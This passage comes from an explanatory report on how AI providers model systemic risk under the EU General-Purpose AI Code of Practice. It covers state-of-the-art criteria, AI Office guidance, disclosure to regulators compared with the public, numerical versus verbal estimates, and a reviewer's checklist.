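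*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by The Future Society, the think tank that co-wrote the memo, notes that the Code has several standards that change as the field develops, such as "best practice", but that the state of the art is the only one the Code expressly requires for risk modelling and model evaluations. Anyone can advance the state of the art if their claim to have done so holds up, for example under peer review, independent reproduction or expert elicitation. *A call for better risk modelling*, a post on LessWrong, describes this as an opportunity, because an outside researcher who improves on existing methods could in theory change what providers have to do.

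A method would have to meet three criteria:

1. **Availability:** providers can feasibly adopt it. Its inventors may keep some details confidential if full publication would be dangerous or make the method less effective.
2. **Proportionality:** no alternative offers a clearly better balance of effectiveness and burden. Where risks are high or uncertain, a more burdensome method may be justified.
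3. **Verifiability:** outsiders can check the claims made for it, which requires clear documentation and, for empirical tests, reproducible results.

Murray and colleagues' method for cyber risks does well on availability, since they have published the steps and a worked example. On proportionality, the burden is fairly clear, since a human panel for all nine scenarios would cost nearly $1 million by the earlier calculation, which a company training the most advanced AI models can afford. The effectiveness is much less clear, because nobody can yet compare the estimated uplift with AI's actual effect on crime. Verifiability is mixed, because outsiders can check the documentation and arithmetic but, without that comparison, not the accuracy of the result. The method is a strong candidate for modelling common cyber attacks, but a much weaker one for deciding whether a particular level of harm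 is acceptable.

The proportionality test has support in EU law. According to the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026), a paper that the AI Office co-authored applies the legal principle of proportionality to the question of how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand. The same principle would favour a simple risk modelling method over a complex one that gives no better basis for a decision.

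Eder and colleagues propose that the AI Office and others monitor gaps in current methods, and that anyone be able to submit evidence for a better one. The AI Office would assess the evidence with help from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts. The Future Society recommends official guidance on how to judge effectiveness, secure channels for submitting evidence, and a register of methods that currently qualify as state of the art, with restricted access to sensitive details.

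A register would help providers more than another definition would. But risk modelling is a small field, and the people who validate a method may also have built it or a similar one. Papadatos and Wisakanto, two of the memo's co-authors, also co-wrote proposals discussed earlier. Their views still deserve attention because few other people know the subject as well, but the AI Office should ask a method's critics, as well as its developers, to review it.

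Ziosi and colleagues classify open problems as a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, or a failure to implement what people already agree on. They don't offer a solution, but the classification helps in judging a provider's excuses. If experts disagree about how to combine probabilities, a provider can reasonably choose one way and explain why. A provider with no written misuse scenarios can't blame scientific uncertainty, because the Code requires scenarios and several methods exist for writing them. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

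### Guidance from the AI Office

The AI Office has begun to add detail to parts of the Code through meetings and commissioned work. Its Signatory Taskforce discussed risk forecasting and scenarios for harmful manipulation at its third meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Forecasting matters because the Code requires each provider to estimate, in its framework, when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest capability tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a time range or a probability distribution, and the provider must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

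*Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the German article on the fourth meeting, argues that such sessions show, long before the first fines, which reading of a measure will prevail. Providers therefore have reason to read the taskforce reports alongside the Code, although a discussion with signatories isn't a binding interpretation.

Contractors are doing some of the technical work. The Capgemini consortium is working on cyber offence, and the consulting firm Technopolis Group says the AI Office has selected it to develop a risk modelling approach and evaluations for sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. These risk models could become the standard in practice if the AI Office uses them to judge providers' submissions. It would then be important to publish at least the models' structure, so that outside experts can challenge it.

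The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows what detailed guidance might look like. It covers Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for risk. The report interprets the commitment's wording and purpose, compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist. Measure 3.3 needs such guidance even more, because its central term is harder to interpret.

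### What providers publish

Claiming to go beyond best practice requires some knowledge of what providers do now. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared company documents with a draft of the Code and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. It expressly does not judge legal compliance, and a sentence about threat modelling in a company's framework does not show how well the company does it.

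After the Code appeared, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* found that no company's framework fully covered the four risks the Code specifies. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. These findings describe earlier frameworks, but they show why a provider can't assume that an existing company policy satisfies the Code.

Readers of a public risk report should look for scenarios, pathways, probabilities, severity and uncertainty. Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of misalignment has something on each, but its conclusions are ratings in words, so readers can follow the reasoning better than they can judge the size of the remaining risk.

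The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, crediting its broader set of evaluations and its varied work with external testers. These are inputs to a risk model, but a provider could test thoroughly and still not explain what a test score implies about the probability of harm. The ranking therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI's risk modelling is state of the art. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that the company has outlined how its practices match the Code. Such a description is useful to an auditor mainly if it points to the evidence behind each claim.

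Signing the Code doesn't guarantee good practice either. In the same index, Mistral, which signed the whole Code, came last, and xAI, which signed the safety chapter, fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta, which didn't sign, rose from sixth to fourth. These are overall safety scores, so a company with a low score may still have good risk models.

Companies now disclose more about how they assess risk, but reviewers still find too little detail in the areas that matter most for risk modelling. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported in December that xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai had joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in sharing more about their risk assessments. Its reviewers objected that companies neglected important categories of risk, did not adequately test whether results held outside the laboratory, and used external reviewers who were not truly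 independent. GovAI also reports limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to worrying findings about biological risks.

### What only the AI Office sees

A public report can leave out a great deal that the Code requires a provider to tell the regulator.

| Subject | For the AI Office | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling | Results for each systemic risk, with information needed to understand them (Measure 7.3) | At most a high-level description of the assessment results (Measure 10.2) |
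| Risk estimates | The estimates and their justification, with and without safeguards | No separate requirement |
| Assumptions | Explanations of how people may use the AI model and build it into other systems | No separate requirement |
| Reason for going ahead | A detailed justification, including the safety margin | No separate requirement |
| Choice of method | A justification, if the AI Office asks (Measure 10.1) | No requirement |

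The provider must give the AI Office its report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public version is a summary, and the provider may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The provider has to publish this summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and doesn't have to publish one for an AI model that qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier model.

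If a public report gives no probabilities, an outsider therefore can't conclude that the provider never estimated any. The AI Office also can't assume that a polished public report is based on a sound calculation.

An AI model may also be in use for three weeks before the AI Office sees the results of the risk modelling. The full report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but a provider that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the provider must send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the general risk landscape. The interim report need not contain the documentation that Measure 7.3 requires, so the results can wait for the full report.

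A provider justifies its choice of method only when the AI Office asks. This is a weak arrangement for a standard as unsettled as the state of the art, because the AI Office has to know enough about a method to ask the right questions before it has seen the provider's case for it. A provider should include this justification in its report, naming the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them.

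Secrecy also makes the state of the art harder to establish. If the best risk models are in confidential reports, outside experts can't reproduce them or apply Eder and colleagues' verifiability criterion. A provider can withhold dangerous details about a pathogen or a software flaw and still publish the structure of its risk model, its averaging method and the way it handles correlated errors. Little of this would help an attacker, and other providers could learn from it.

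### Numbers or words

Even if everyone agreed on a model's structure, they could still disagree about whether to put numbers on it. Critics object that a precise figure makes a guess look like a measurement. The Reactor Safety Study supports this objection, because its engineers, though careful, greatly understated their uncertainty. The US Navy's submarine programme avoids the problem by excluding probabilistic estimates from certification.

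Critics also worry that a provider can adjust the numbers until the result is acceptable. Suppose a risk model multiplies eight parameters to get an expected harm of €200 million a year, and the provider's limit is €100 million. If the modellers reduce each parameter by 10%, the result is

$$€200\text{m} \times 0.9^8 \approx €86\text{m}$$

Each reduction is well within the range of expert disagreement, and the AI model now passes. This can happen without anyone lying, because a team under pressure may resolve every doubtful case in the same direction.

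Defenders reply that verbal ratings hide the same guesses. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 1% and another 20%, and neither will notice the disagreement. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that risk-based regulation is incomplete without a measurable definition of risk. It proposes setting a threshold and verifying statistically that an AI system stays below it. This works best for failures that testers can sample. For example, to show with 95% confidence that an AI model fails less than once in 1,000 requests, they need about 3,000 representative requests without a failure. They have no comparable sample for estimating how many people would attempt a biological attack.

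Verbal ratings can also be manipulated, and more easily than numerical estimates. It took eight changes to reduce €200 million to €86 million, and an auditor can question each of them, whereas a rating can go from "moderate" to "low" in a single change that an auditor can't check if nobody has defined the two ratings.

The Code's position is between the critics' and the defenders'. It allows qualitative estimates, so an auditor can't reject a report merely for having no percentages, but the provider must still justify the estimate it chose.

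The problem with undefined labels is clearest when a provider has to combine them. Measure 4.1 requires the provider to find both each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk acceptable. Suppose it rates all four specified risks as "low". If "low" means a 1% chance of serious harm per year and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such harm in a year is about 4%. If "low" means 5%, the chance is about 19%. A regulator who sees only the four ratings can't tell which of these figures applies.

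A range is often the best compromise, and the Code also accepts ranges. An estimate of a 10% to 50% chance of €10 million to €100 million in damage avoids false precision, and another expert can still dispute it. Where the evidence can't support even a wide range, as with loss of control, a provider that uses a defined label instead should show the AI Office any numbers it used to choose the label.

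### A checklist for a submitted risk model

A reviewer can apply these questions to a quantitative or qualitative risk model. One bad answer shows which part of the provider's argument needs more work before anyone relies on it, but it doesn't mean that the AI model is dangerous.

| Question | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Does each scenario specify who causes the harm, to whom, by which steps and in what period? | Two readers would count different incidents as examples of it |
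| Can the provider explain what it left out? | The report lists the chosen scenarios but no rejected ones |
| Does a pathway connect the AI model to the harm? | A benchmark score stands next to a risk rating with no steps between them |
| Does the structure suit the risk? | Every risk has the same diagram, including loss of control |
| Is the comparison case clear? | The report gives an uplift without saying whether the alternative is no AI, existing AI or the provider's previous model |
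| Do evaluation results affect the estimate? | The estimate would be the same if the AI model had scored much better |
| Can a reviewer trace expert judgements? | Only the average appears, without individual answers or reasons |
| Does uncertainty carry through to the result? | The inputs have wide ranges, but the total is a single figure |
| Does the risk model allow for shared causes? | It multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards that the same trick could defeat |
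| Does it include rare, extreme losses? | The largest loss considered is close to the average one |
| Do the words have defined meanings? | "Low" has no range or description, or its meaning changes between risks |
| Has anyone outside the team tried to prove it wrong? | The reviewers checked the wording but not the assumptions or calculations |
| Does the provider justify its choice of method? | The only reason given is that other companies use it |
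| Will new evidence change it? | The report names no event that would trigger a revision |
| Could the result have stopped the release? | The provider would have gone ahead even if the estimate had been ten times higher |
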